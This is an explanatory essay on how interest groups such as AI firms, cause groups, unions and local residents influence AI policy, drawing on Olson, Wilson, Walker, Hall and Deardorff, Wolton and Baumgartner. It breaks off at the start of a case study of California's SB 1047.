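# Interest Groups in AI Policy: Lobbying, Public Mobilisation and Committed Members

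## Who tries to influence AI policy, and why some groups organise more easily

Interest groups are organisations that try to influence public policy without seeking to govern. In artificial intelligence (AI), they dispute questions such as which safety tests a developer must run before releasing a powerful model, who pays when a system does harm, whether American states may write their own rules, and where companies may build data centres. Some represent a few firms with large sums at stake, while others claim to speak for millions of people. Political scientists have long observed that small groups tend to organise faster than large ones, and their explanations account for much of the difference in which groups take part when legislators consider AI.

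### The groups and their methods

AI companies and their investors have the most direct financial interest in AI policy. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta employ their own lobbyists and belong to trade associations, and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz lobby to protect the start-ups they have invested in. Expert policy organisations, such as think tanks and specialist non-profits, supply officials with research and often with draft legislation. Cause groups bring together people who share a belief and have no economic stake in the outcome. Examples include ControlAI, which lobbies British parliamentarians about the dangers of superintelligent machines, and the volunteer network PauseAI.

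Unions and parents' groups come to AI from older concerns, such as wages, performers' rights over their own likeness, and what children meet online. Local residents mostly enter the politics of AI when a company proposes a data centre near their homes, and they tend to care about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Employees of AI companies press their own managers as well as governments, and their skills are scarce enough to give them some power. In 2018, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter that halted the company's work on AI for military targeting. (80,000 Hours is a careers charity that recommends advocacy jobs, so it has a reason to think well of them. Its largest funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.)

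Most of these groups combine inside and outside lobbying. Inside lobbying is direct, mostly private work with officials, such as meetings, drafting and expert advice. Outside lobbying puts pressure on officials through the public, using protests, calls from constituents, advertising and media campaigns. Advocacy organisations hire different people for each. The typical jobs that 80,000 Hours lists include a government-affairs lead, who maintains relations with congressional staff, and an organising director, who recruits volunteers and runs protests or call-in campaigns.

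### Why shared interests do not organise themselves

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily organise to pursue it, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. Until the 1960s, most political scientists had assumed that they would. A favourable law is a collective good, which means that once it passes, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing to bring it about. Each member therefore does best by free riding, or leaving others to contribute. If enough members reason this way, nobody contributes and the group gets nothing.

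Later writers often condense the argument into a condition for contributing. A person joins if

(change in the chance of winning × personal stake) + selective incentives + purposive incentives > cost of joining

A selective incentive is a benefit that only contributors receive, such as cheap insurance or a professional journal. A purposive incentive is the satisfaction of working for a cause one believes in. The formula is closer to the one William Riker and Peter Ordeshook published in 1968 to explain why people vote than to Olson's own notation, but it shows clearly where firms and citizens differ.

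Suppose defeating a bill would be worth $100 million to five AI firms, split equally, and a campaign certain to defeat it would cost $10 million. Each firm would gain $20 million, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $10 million ahead. The campaign will therefore probably happen even if the other four contribute nothing. By Olson's test, a member will pay alone if its share of the group's gain (here one fifth) is larger than the ratio of the total cost to the total gain (here one tenth). With more than ten equal firms, each firm's share would be too small for it to pay alone. The five firms would also fail the test if the campaign had less than an even chance of success, because each firm's expected gain would then be less than $10 million.

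Differences in size help the group as a whole, but at the expense of its largest member. If one firm stood to gain $60 million and the other four $10 million each, only the large firm would have a reason to pay, and the small ones would collect their $10 million without contributing. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. He also showed that such groups spend less than would be best for them as a whole. If five firms share the gains equally, each will add another dollar to the campaign only if that dollar brings the industry at least five, since four of the five go to its competitors.

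Olson argued that competitors can cooperate in this way because a market and a lobby are different kinds of contest. When one firm sells more at a given price, its rivals must sell less, so each would like the others to disappear. A law that relieves one firm of a burden can relieve any number of others at no loss to the first, so firms welcome allies when they lobby. AI regulation does not always fit this argument, because legislators often set thresholds, which can exempt one developer but cover another. 80,000 Hours reports that large developers were still manoeuvring over definitions and scope in the final hours of negotiations over California's 2025 frontier AI law.

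Suppose a citizen values her own survival at $10 million, which is of the same order as the figures US agencies use to weigh the cost of a safety rule against the deaths it would prevent. A proposed AI law would cut her risk of death by one percentage point, so its passage is worth $100,000 to her. If joining a campaign raises the chance of passage by one in a million, her expected gain from joining is ten cents. An evening of her time is worth more to her than that, and she gets the law's full benefit even if it passes without her help.

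If 100 million people are in her position, the law is worth $10 trillion to them together, which is 100,000 times what the five firms stood to gain from their campaign. Even so, the citizens may have no campaign to match the firms'. An interest is diffuse when no one person's effort noticeably affects the outcome. People often describe diffuse interests as small, and they usually are, such as a few cents on the price of sugar, but an interest can be diffuse even when each person's life is at stake. So sincerely believing that AI might kill everyone does not remove the temptation to leave the work to others.

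Olson allowed for an exception in a footnote on utopian movements, where he observed that if the promised benefit is infinite, even a tiny improvement in its chances can be worth a member's contribution. Some people regard human extinction as an infinite loss. But if our citizen puts a finite value on her life and an evening costs her $50, that value would have to be at least $5 billion for self-interest alone to get her to the meeting.

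The calculation changes if she cares about other people, though Olson disagreed. He argued that even a wholly unselfish rational person would withhold a contribution with no perceptible effect, and compared such a contribution to fighting a flood with a pail. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called it a mistake to ignore very small chances when the stakes for others are very large. Parfit's argument is stronger on the numbers above. A one-in-a-million chance of a benefit worth $10 trillion to 100 million people has an expected value of $10 million, which is a strong reason to give up an evening or a career. 80,000 Hours reasons similarly when it says the problems are pressing enough to justify many attempts with uncertain results. The weak point is that nobody can measure the one-in-a-million chance. But the argument does suggest that the people who join a cause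 group early will be those used to thinking about large numbers of strangers and small probabilities, who are not a cross-section of the public.

### Small, middling and latent groups

The two examples are at opposite ends of a range. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost alone. He called it "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether a given member helps. Groups between these two have no member who would pay alone, but each member can see what the others are doing. These groups may or may not act, and they need some agreement among their members to do so.

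Organising is itself a further obstacle for large groups. Someone has to find the members, bargain over who pays what, and staff an office before the group can lobby. A group that already exists for another purpose has done this work, which is probably the best explanation for the prominence of unions and parents' organisations in AI politics. An actors' union that wants to lobby about synthetic performers already has members, dues and lawyers. Olson thought that unions in turn survived mostly because of compulsory membership, and he treated their lobbying as a by-product of it. When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, the opposition that 80,000 Hours describes consisted of child-safety advocates, state officials, artists and AI safety groups, and many of these people had organised for reasons unconnected with AI.

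Local residents have a different advantage in social pressure. Olson noted that it works among people who meet face to face, because neighbours can shun those who don't help and praise those who do. A few hundred households near a proposed data centre make a group of about the right size for this. Each household also has a visible stake, and a planning meeting is close by.

### What members get for joining

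Olson concentrated on economic groups, where material rewards explain a good deal. Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson had offered a fuller list of incentives in *Incentive Systems* (1961). Material incentives, such as wages, discounts and contracts, have a money value. Solidary incentives, such as friendship, status and the pleasure of belonging, come from associating with others. Purposive incentives come from the organisation's aims, and members feel them as the satisfaction of having done something about a wrong.

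A purposive incentive is the satisfaction of having worked for a law, which is different from wanting the law to pass. Everyone benefits if the law passes, but only those who worked for it get that satisfaction, so it can be enough to make someone contribute when their expected gain is ten cents. Olson accepted this logic, writing that a moral code can mobilise a large group if only those who shirk feel guilty. But he refused to use moral motives to explain any of his cases, partly because nobody can prove why a person acted.

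Clark and Wilson's more useful point for AI is that the incentive a group offers its members affects how the group behaves. Leaders who offer material rewards can change their policy positions without losing many members, since nobody joined for the positions. Leaders who offer company and friendship tend to avoid controversy. Leaders who can offer only a purpose are the least free to compromise, because every compromise reduces the one thing that members receive, and a dispute over aims can split the organisation. A trade association can accept one clause in return for removing another that its members dislike, but a volunteer group that demands a halt to AI development cannot so easily settle for a reporting requirement. Professional advocates receive a salary, which is a material incentive and makes compromise easier to bear. Consistent with this, 80,000 Hours advises people considering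 such work to be pragmatic, and warns that those who would be unhappy with incremental progress would probably not enjoy it.

### Who pays and who gains

After his work on members, James Q. Wilson turned to policies. In *Political Organizations* (1973) and *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether their costs and their benefits each fall on a few people or on many, and argued that each combination produces its own kind of politics. The AI examples in the table apply his scheme to cases he did not discuss.

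| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: both sides organise. A data centre that a developer wants and the neighbours oppose. | Client politics: the beneficiaries lobby quietly and few people resist. A tax break for AI developers. |
| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: the payers fight hard, and someone must rouse the public. Safety duties for the largest AI developers. | Majoritarian politics: no group has much reason to organise, and general opinion matters most. Publicly funded teaching about AI in schools. |

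AI safety rules belong at the bottom left. A few developers bear the direct cost of tests, reports and possible liability, while everybody benefits from any reduction in catastrophic risk. Olson's reasoning alone implies that such rules should almost never pass. Wilson credited the American car-safety and anti-pollution laws of the 1960s and 1970s to policy entrepreneurs, meaning politicians or campaigners who seize on a scandal or crisis, tie the bill to widely held values, and put the industry on the defensive. State Senator Scott Wiener, who carried two frontier AI bills through the California legislature, played a similar role.

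The comparison with cars is imperfect because campaigners for AI safety have a harder case to make. When Congress acted on car safety, tens of thousands of Americans were dying on the roads every year, and the families of the dead could testify. The worst harms feared from AI have not happened, and if a rule prevents a disaster, nobody will know whom it saved. Harm to children from chatbots is much closer to the car-safety pattern, which may be partly why parents' groups have been such useful allies.

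Wilson wrote of *perceived* costs and benefits, and part of the dispute over any AI bill is about which box of the table it belongs in. Opponents of safety rules say the costs would reach beyond a few rich companies. They expect the rules to slow medical and economic progress, burden start-ups that cannot afford to comply, and give China a lead. If the public accepts this, the bill moves to the right-hand side of the table, where the industry is one loser among many and no longer looks like a special interest. Supporters answer that the rules apply only to the largest developers and mostly require what careful developers already do.

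### Patrons and resources

If most citizens free ride and most cause groups have little of material value to sell, those groups need another source of money. The political scientist Jack Walker (1983) looked for that source in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*. In 1980 and 1981 he sent questionnaires to 913 voluntary associations with an interest in US national policy, and 564 gave usable answers. Most were organised around occupations: 179 drew their members mainly from profit-making business, 201 from government and non-profit work, and 67 from both. Only 117, about a fifth, were citizen groups open to anyone.

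Earlier research had concentrated on how leaders attract and keep members, but Walker concluded that a group's origin and survival depend even more on whether its leaders can raise money from outside the membership. This money comes from patrons, meaning large donors, foundations and, in Walker's study, government agencies, whose support replaces or supplements dues. A patron can get round the free-rider problem because one rich person who cares enough about an outcome is in effect a very small group, "privileged" in Olson's sense, and can pay for a campaign on behalf of millions who contribute nothing.

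Walker took his sample from a directory of Washington organisations, so his survey covered only groups that had survived long enough to be listed. He could not compare groups that failed for lack of a patron with those that failed despite having one. He also left out non-profits without members and university research centres. Much AI policy activity happens in such organisations, so his figures, if anything, understate how much patrons matter in that field. More recent scholars have kept his main idea but qualified it. *Resources and Agendas* (2021) restates his work and describes two routes to organisation, an existing base of members or access to patronage. Marchetti (2021), in *The Modern Legacy of Mobilizing Interest Groups in America*, thinks his findings on patrons need re-examining now that groups can mobilise people online.

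A few wealthy donors have helped fund AI safety organisations. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their safety practices and works on policy in the United States, the European Union and the United Nations. Most of its wealth came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, made large early grants to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit. American tax law prevents private foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying and limits how much lobbying a charity may do, so groups that want to press for particular bills often set up a separate arm, such as the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund.

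Walker's sociologist contemporaries reached similar conclusions about protest movements. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977), John McCarthy and Mayer Zald observed that a society nearly always has enough discontent to support a movement, so discontent cannot explain why one appears at a particular time. They looked instead at money, labour, skills and facilities, and at the organisations that gather them. They defined a movement as a set of opinions and preferences for change in a population, and a movement organisation as a formal body that tries to put those preferences into effect. Several such organisations compete for the same supporters, much as firms compete for customers. McCarthy and Zald also distinguished between people who stand to benefit from a movement's success and "conscience constituents", who give money or time without expecting to benefit directly.

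This last distinction does not fit AI well, because a donor who fears human extinction is a beneficiary of his own gift, as is everyone else alive. The rest of the theory applies well. Public unease about AI does not become a campaign until someone pays for staff, and staff may be harder to find than money. 80,000 Hours reports that AI advocacy organisations struggle to find good candidates as they grow, because the field has no established training route comparable to research fellowships. It also cites a survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy as the most under-resourced part of their field relative to its importance.

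Leaders who depend on a few foundations for money will pay attention to what those foundations think, whatever their members or the public may think. Opponents can also question whom such a group represents. Critics of AI safety groups raise this question about Moskovitz's money, and the safety groups raise it about organisations that technology companies fund. Knowing who funds a group helps in judging whether it would exist without its patron, which is some evidence of how much public support it has, though it does not settle whether the group's arguments are right.

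### The objection that large groups do form

Large groups do act to achieve their common interests, although Olson's book claimed that rational, self-interested people in them will not. The political economist Elinor Ostrom records that this claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Walker's respondents included Common Cause and other bodies formed only around an idea. The environmental, civil rights and women's movements all drew large numbers of people, most of whom were free not to take part. John Ledyard's 1995 survey of laboratory experiments on public goods found that strangers also contribute when they can either keep their money or put it into a common pot. They typically start by giving about half of what would be best for the group, and give less as the rounds go by.

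Olson replied that economic groups, at least, attract members through the other benefits they provide. The American Farm Bureau Federation grew from 163,000 members in 1933 to more than a million and a half after 1953, and was among the largest lobbies in the country. But its membership rose fastest in periods when its policies seem to have been least popular. Farmers were joining for technical help from government agents and for insurance and cooperatives that normally dealt only with members. The National Farmers Organization tried to do without such selective incentives. It had great trouble finding members, and its attempts to hold produce off the market failed. Olson said that lasting success in withholding produce, without violence or selective incentives, would tend to refute his theory.

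A second defence of Olson's theory is that many kinds of participation take so little effort that people hardly consider whether they are worthwhile. Olson suggested that this is often true of voting and signing petitions. Tens of thousands of signatures on an open letter about AI are therefore compatible with his theory, and are poor evidence that the signatories would do anything more demanding.

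*The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993), by Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver, raises another objection to Olson's theory. Many collective goods cost about the same to provide however large the group is, whereas Olson had supposed that larger groups face larger costs. Persuading a legislature to pass a law, for example, costs about the same whether it protects a million people or a hundred million. A larger population is then an advantage, because it is more likely to contain a few people with unusual resources or conviction, and those few may be all that a campaign needs. If one adult in 100,000 were willing to work on AI risk for little or no pay, a country with 250 million adults would supply 2,500 of them. Early contributors can also make later contributions more effective and so draw in people who would never have gone first. For AI, this seems the strongest of the objections,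 because it explains how a serious campaign can exist even though the typical citizen free rides as Olson described.

Another challenge comes from Gunnar Trumbull, who argued in *Strength in Numbers* (2012) that once diffuse groups such as consumers, patients and pensioners are represented, they have often won against concentrated industries. He argued that this is because officials regard these groups as more legitimate and are suspicious of firms that plead for themselves. AI companies seem aware of this, and present their positions in terms of national security, small business and consumer choice far more often than profit.

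Some committed members take part even though they get no insurance and give up more than a threshold amount of time or money. We can always say that they receive a purposive incentive, the satisfaction of serving a cause. Olson saw the danger in this: if every act counts as rational because the actor must have got some satisfaction from it, no observation could count against the theory. He said instead that his theory was of little use for philanthropic and religious lobbies, and that psychology might better explain people who work for lost causes. Appeals to conviction are testable only if they imply something observable apart from joining, such as whether members leave after a compromise or keep coming when nobody pays them and the campaign is losing.

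## How inside lobbying and outside pressure work together

Once a group has money and staff, its leaders must decide how to divide their effort between officials and the public. Private lobbying mostly helps politicians who already agree with the group get more done, while public pressure mostly shows politicians which issues voters will remember. Each method can also change how well the other works, since a legislator bargains differently with a lobbyist who could have constituents calling her office by the end of the week.

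### Helping allies

Students of Congress have known since the 1960s that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, although people often imagine them changing reluctant politicians' minds with arguments or campaign money. Political action committees (PACs), through which American interest groups give to candidates, also favour allies and give modest amounts. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, cite an estimate that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by adding only about $180 to their contributions, a sum so small that it casts doubt on the idea that contributions buy votes.

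Hall and Deardorff's explanation starts from the fact that a legislator supports more causes than she has time for. To influence a bill, she has to draft amendments, find votes and negotiate, which takes time from other issues. A lobbyist works on very few issues and knows them well. He can give her policy analysis, political intelligence (such as who is wavering) and labour, such as a draft speech. She can then do more of what she already wanted to do. In economic terms, lobbying loosens her budget constraint without changing her preferences.

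Suppose two legislators both want independent safety audits of AI developers, and each has 100 hours of staff time a month. One office spends 10 of those hours on AI and the other spends 60. A lobbyist can save either office 10 hours by writing a speech for it. If each office divides the saved time in the same way as the rest of its time, the less interested office will spend one more hour on AI and the more interested office will spend six more. So a lobbyist who wants progress on AI should help the more interested legislator, even though she needs less persuading.

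Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying is more like a matching grant than a gift of labour, because the more time a legislator's office puts into an issue, the more help it gets from the lobbyist. A lobbyist's idea for an amendment has no effect until a legislator offers it, and her aide has to put off other work to develop it with the lobbyist. This draws the office's effort towards the lobbyist's issue and may leave less for others.

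The main implication of Hall and Deardorff's model is that lobbying enables allies more than it converts opponents. Lobbyists should concentrate on their strongest allies, especially productive ones such as committee chairs, and leave their opponents alone. The model also explains why politicians welcome groups that have no money to give and no voters to mobilise. For example, a think tank with a few specialists in testing AI models is useful to a legislator's office that has none. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's mind directly only when the legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. They argue that these conditions seldom occur together because much of a bill's content is settled in committee or behind the scenes.

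Hall and Deardorff argue that a legislator can truthfully deny that lobbyists have corrupted her, even though the legislature as a whole will work hardest for the interests that can afford lobbyists. They regard this as a failure of equal representation, although no individual has behaved badly.

Foster (2021), in *Testing theories of lobbying*, argues that data on whether firms lobby allies or opponents are too ambiguous to show what lobbying does. A legislator may be an ally today because of an unrecorded favour or argument from years ago. Politicians may also play a more active part than the basic model allows. In *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, Ellis and Groll develop a version in which policymakers act strategically to induce the subsidies they receive.

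Some kinds of testimony may help a proposal more than others. Cameron's *Exploiting Information Power*, a draft textbook chapter, describes a study in which the sociologist Paul Burstein took 60 policy proposals from the Congress of 1989–90 and coded the testimony at the 66 hearings held on 27 of them. Supporters emphasized how important the problem was. Opponents mostly didn't address this, and nearly four-fifths of them claimed that the proposed solution would fail or backfire. Proposals were more likely to pass when supporters argued that the solution would work and when advocates brought more evidence, but arguments about the problem's importance made no difference. Cameron cautions that it would be "a huge stretch" to credit the testimony with the outcomes, since much else happens in private and any proposal that gets a hearing already matters to someone. Still, the pattern should worry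 AI safety advocates who have spent more effort describing the danger than showing that a particular rule would reduce it.

### What a flood of calls tells a legislator

Legislators can learn from polls what voters think about AI, but it is harder to learn the issue's salience, meaning how much it matters to voters compared with other issues. A voter who tells a pollster that she favours regulation may never think about it again. Outside lobbying can provide this information, because people who care about an issue are more likely to make the effort to call an office or travel to a protest.

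The size of this effect depends on how often calls come when voters do not care. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that voters in her district care about an AI bill. If they do, the chance of a flood of calls is 0.8, and if they do not, it is 0.1. When the flood arrives, Bayes' rule gives her new estimate:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 67%

Now suppose she knows that lobbying firms can produce astroturf, which is organised or paid activity presented as spontaneous public feeling. If this raises the chance of a flood of calls from an indifferent district to 0.4, the same calls raise her estimate that the district cares only to 0.16 / 0.48, or 33%. A flood was eight times as likely from a district that cared as from an indifferent one, and now it is only twice as likely. Groups with real support lose influence along with those that faked it, so the claim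 that movement-building makes concern about AI look manufactured would do serious damage if legislators believed it. One remedy is to ask supporters for something harder to fake, such as a meeting in person.

Legislators also learn from a failed campaign. If a group asks people to call and few do, the legislator's estimate in the original example falls from 20% to about 5%. A group whose supporters may not call is better off not asking them to, which leaves her estimate at 20%.

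Kollman's *Outside Lobbying* (1998) draws on interviews with more than ninety interest group leaders and policymakers, who worked on issues from the North American Free Trade Agreement to housing for the poor. Kollman compared the groups' positions and activities with opinion data and concluded that leaders mostly appeal to the public when they believe their position is already popular, though he found many exceptions. Earlier scholars had thought that groups went public mainly for internal reasons, such as recruiting members. On Kollman's account, a campaign can more easily make a popular but neglected position pressing than make an unpopular position popular.

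The same calls affect legislators differently depending on where they stand. Hall and Deardorff give the example of a lung charity that teaches parents how air pollution harms children with asthma. A legislator who already favours cleaner air votes as she would have anyway, but she works harder for it because more people will now give her credit. A firm opponent also keeps his vote, but he becomes less active to avoid blame. Only legislators near the middle may switch sides. A campaign can therefore succeed without changing any votes if it makes allies more active and opponents less so. Private help then becomes more valuable too, because an ally with more work to do needs the draft amendments.

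### Widening the conflict

Kollman's finding explains which groups can expect a public campaign to go well, but popular groups also lobby in private, and many never go public. In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider offered a reason for choosing between private lobbying and public campaigning. He compared politics to a fight that draws a crowd. The crowd outnumbers the fighters, so the result depends on how many bystanders join in and on which side. A group that is losing in private therefore has a reason to involve the public, which its winning opponent wants to keep out.

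Schattschneider and Kollman together suggest that groups have the best reason to go public when they are losing in private but hold popular opinions. If polls show support for AI safety rules while legislators mostly hear from developers, campaigners for the rules are in this position. A group that is losing in private with unpopular opinions also has a motive to widen the conflict, but doing so may only reveal how few people agree with it. People who join the conflict may also bring their own concerns, and once a dispute over testing requirements becomes a public argument about jobs, children or China, the people who started it no longer control what it is about.

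Pepper Culpepper reached a similar conclusion about business in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), which compared rules on corporate takeovers in several European countries and Japan. When voters pay little attention, politicians have no reason to master a technical subject, so they defer to managers who know it. Managers also gain when rules are written in small expert committees that the press rarely covers. When public attention rises, politicians can win votes by acting against business, and expertise counts for less. The quiet stages of AI policy, such as deciding how to measure a model's computing power or what a safety report must contain, have the features that favour business in Culpepper's account. A group that wins a public fight over a bill can still lose some of what it won when officials write the technical standards, unless it keeps some specialists working on them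 after the public has lost interest.

### Threats, promises and compromises

Wolton (2021), in *Lobbying, inside and out*, put private and public lobbying into a single game-theoretic model. It has three players: a politician who wants a reform, an interest group that also wants it, and an interest group that prefers the law as it stands. Each group is either strong or weak, meaning that lobbying costs it little or much, and only the group itself knows which. In the version that Wolton (2016) circulated as a working paper, the players move in this order:

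1. Both groups decide how much to spend on inside lobbying, and the politician sees what they do.
2. The politician chooses the size of the reform, from 0 (no change) to 1 (everything she wants).
3. The opposing group decides whether to campaign in public against the bill. If it stays quiet, the bill passes.
4. If the group does campaign, the politician can drop the bill, defend it alone, or ask the supporting group to help, which halves her costs.
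5. If she asks for help, the supporting group decides whether to campaign. Without its help the bill fails, and with it the bill has some chance of passing.

Inside lobbying has a narrower role here than in Hall and Deardorff's account, where it supplies legislators with labour and expertise. Here the spending matters only because it shows how willing a group is to fight in public later.

An example with invented numbers shows how a threat works. Suppose a full reform would be a gain of 1 for the politician and a loss of 1 for the opposing group, with partial reforms counted in proportion. A campaign against the bill would cost the group 0.2 and cut the bill's chance of passing from 100% to 60%. Against a full reform, the campaign is worthwhile because it reduces the group's expected loss by 0.4. Against half the reform, it reduces the expected loss by only 0.2, so the group just breaks even.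 The politician can therefore have half her reform for certain, or try for all of it with a 60% chance and a fight. If the fight itself is a loss of 0.16 to her, trying for the full reform is worth 0.44 (0.6 minus 0.16), which is less than the 0.5 she gets by settling. She settles for half, and the group has halved the bill without running a campaign.

The threat works only if the politician believes that the group is strong. A strong group may be able to prove its strength by spending more on inside lobbying than a weak one would, and in that case higher spending is associated with a compromise in its favour. But Wolton found that strong opponents can distinguish themselves this way only when their costs are in a middle range. Outside that range, strong and weak groups spend the same, and the politician has to rely on what she already believed. An opposing group that launches a public campaign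 has failed to get the bill moderated at the drafting stage.

A group that wants reform faces a different problem. If it is strong and campaigns alongside the politician, her cost falls to 0.08 and full reform is worth 0.52 to her, so she goes ahead with it. The group must then pay for its own campaign. A weak group could not afford to, so an ambitious bill that relied on its help would fail. It would much rather have the compromise, so it needs to convince the politician that it is poor. Saying so is not enough, because a strong group might also claim to be poor to avoid paying for a campaign.

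A weak group can make its claim to be weak believable by spending on inside lobbying. Suppose a public campaign would cost a strong supporting group 0.2. That group would get 0.4 on average from an ambitious bill (0.6 minus 0.2) and 0.5 from a compromise, so it would gain only 0.1 by pretending to be weak. A weak group gets nothing from the ambitious bill and 0.5 from the compromise, so it is willing to spend more to be treated as weak, even though each unit of lobbying costs it more. Wolton calls this pleading poverty. A strong group saves its money for the public campaign and spends more than the weak one in total.

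The model predicts a compromise when a group seeking change spends heavily on inside lobbying, and a comprehensive reform when it campaigns in public. This result depends on treating inside spending only as a signal, which is the model's least realistic feature. An AI safety group that employs ten people to draft amendments for allies may simply be doing the useful work that Hall and Deardorff described, and its payroll is not evidence that it would lose a public fight. The model also assumes a politician who wants the reform from the start, so it explains little about how a group might create such a politician where none exists.

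The point about threats is more robust, and it makes influence hard to measure. Wolton writes that promises are effective only if groups act on them, while threats are effective when groups don't carry them out. An AI company that could fund a large advertising campaign may get a clause removed because legislators know it could. Neither its disclosed spending nor the public record would then show anything unusual.

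### Resources and the advantage of the status quo

Journalists and scholars tend to study famous lobbying fights, which are not typical. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) tried to find out what usually happens. They sampled organisations from federal lobbying disclosure reports, giving the most active lobbies the best chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist from each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. One answer concerned what Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays social workers who treat patients in nursing homes.

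Between 1999 and 2002, Baumgartner and colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 issues. They counted 214 "sides", each a set of people who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. They also counted 2,221 leading advocates, about 40% of whom were government officials. They followed each issue for about four years and recorded whether each side got all, some or none of what it wanted.

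Sixty per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. The richer side of an issue won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the measure of wealth. Allies in government were more useful than money. Sides supported by officials such as committee chairs did better on three of the study's four measures of success, which is consistent with Hall and Deardorff's theory. Defending the existing policy was one of the best predictors of success.

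Defenders of existing policy have an easier task than people who want to change it. A bill has to get onto a crowded agenda and then survive committees, votes in both chambers and the president, while its opponents need to stop it only once. This favours developers who oppose new AI laws in countries and states that have few of them. Where a legislature has already passed an AI law, it favours the people who want to keep that law over the companies that want to change it.

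Money may still help a group win, even though the link between money and success is weak. Rich interests tend to attract rich opponents, as happened when business groups and their critics fought over trade with China. Groups also decide how much to spend based on their chances and what their rivals are doing. Many coalitions included both rich and poor members, who by definition won or lost together, so any one member's wealth could not predict the result well.

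Such coalitions combine resources that few organisations have alone. When telephone companies wanted Congress to abolish a 3% excise tax on calls, they paid for the whole campaign and recruited consumer and Mexican-American organisations to give it "a human face". The recruits sincerely disliked the tax, but the campaign failed. AIDS activists and drug companies, who usually oppose each other on prices, succeeded when they lobbied together for public money to buy medicines. The companies contributed $5,000 each and the activist groups $500 each.

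Other writers drew a less comfortable lesson from the same results. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, stressed in a review that money still secures a place in Washington politics, and that issues important to the poor hardly appeared on the agenda. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tried to reconcile the book with research by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of the most powerful interest groups help predict which policies the government adopts. The foundation, which campaigned for open government, suggested that total spending on the two sides cancels out while a small top tier of groups keeps its influence.

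Studies of attempts to *change* policy also call for caution because existing law already reflects powerful groups' past victories. Such a study can find that the rich win only half the time even if existing law suits them very well.

Culpepper's argument that quiet politics favours business applies best when an industry is united against a public that is not paying attention. Most of the issues in the book were obscure. More than 70% had no television news coverage, and only four had prompted interest groups to run televised advertisements. Yet the wealthier side did no better than chance, probably because businesses or professions were lobbying on both sides of many obscure issues. For AI policy, it is therefore important to know whether large developers, start-ups and the companies that buy their products want the same thing.

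Baumgartner and colleagues also found that citizen groups played a disproportionately large role. They made up 15% of the organisations that supplied the issues studied, but 26% of the interest groups that other participants named as major players. However, businesses were more than twice as likely as citizen groups to have allies at the highest levels, such as party leaders and White House officials.

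### Which method works better

De Bruycker and Beyers (2018), in *Lobbying strategies and success*, compared inside lobbying and outside pressure in the European Union, using media coverage and more than 200 interviews with practitioners who had worked on 78 proposals for EU legislation. They measured success by whether a group achieved its policy objectives, which does not establish that its lobbying was the cause.

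How well inside and outside lobbying worked depended on the group's other tactics and on the type of issue, and neither was better in general. Outside lobbying was associated with success when the group's position had popular backing in the media debate and when the group worked in a coalition. Kollman's interviewees chose to go public under a similar condition, when their position was popular. The telephone companies had also sought consumer groups as coalition partners, although that coalition failed. In related research that De Bruycker described on an LSE blog, both corporate lobbies and citizen groups did better when they appealed to the public interest in the news.

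These results do not show that a group would do better by switching methods, because groups consider their chances of winning when they choose their methods. Suppose that public campaigns have no effect, that half of all positions are popular and win 60% of the time, and that the other half are unpopular and win 30% of the time. If groups campaign for 80% of the popular positions and 20% of the unpopular ones, positions with a campaign will win 54% of the time and those without one 36%. A researcher who did not know which positions were popular would wrongly attribute the 18-point difference to the campaigns.

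The bias can also make campaigns look less effective than they are. If groups go public only when private lobbying has failed, as Schattschneider expected and as Wolton's model implies for opponents of reform, then campaigns will cluster around bills that were already going badly for the groups. The campaigns will look useless or harmful even if they rescue some cases that would otherwise have been lost. Researchers can control for popularity, salience and resources, but they cannot observe how a group's leaders privately rated their chances or count the threats that worked without a campaign.

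Random assignment removes this problem where possible. Daniel Bergan's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) describes a New Hampshire experiment in which two public-interest groups asked their members to email some state legislators and not others about a bill on smoke-free workplaces. The emails substantially affected how legislators voted. This is better evidence that constituents' messages can matter than any comparison of groups that chose their own tactics, but it concerns one bill in one state with an unusually large legislature, whose members may receive few emails.

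## California's frontier AI bills: SB 1047 and SB 53

Nobody has run an experiment like the New Hampshire one on an AI bill, but two California bills allow a rough substitute. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Many of the same groups fought over both bills, so comparing them gives some idea of what private bargaining and public campaigning each contributed.

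### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, published an outline of an AI safety law in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 the following February. He said he was acting at state level because Congress had passed no such law. The bill covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. No model known at the time met those criteria.

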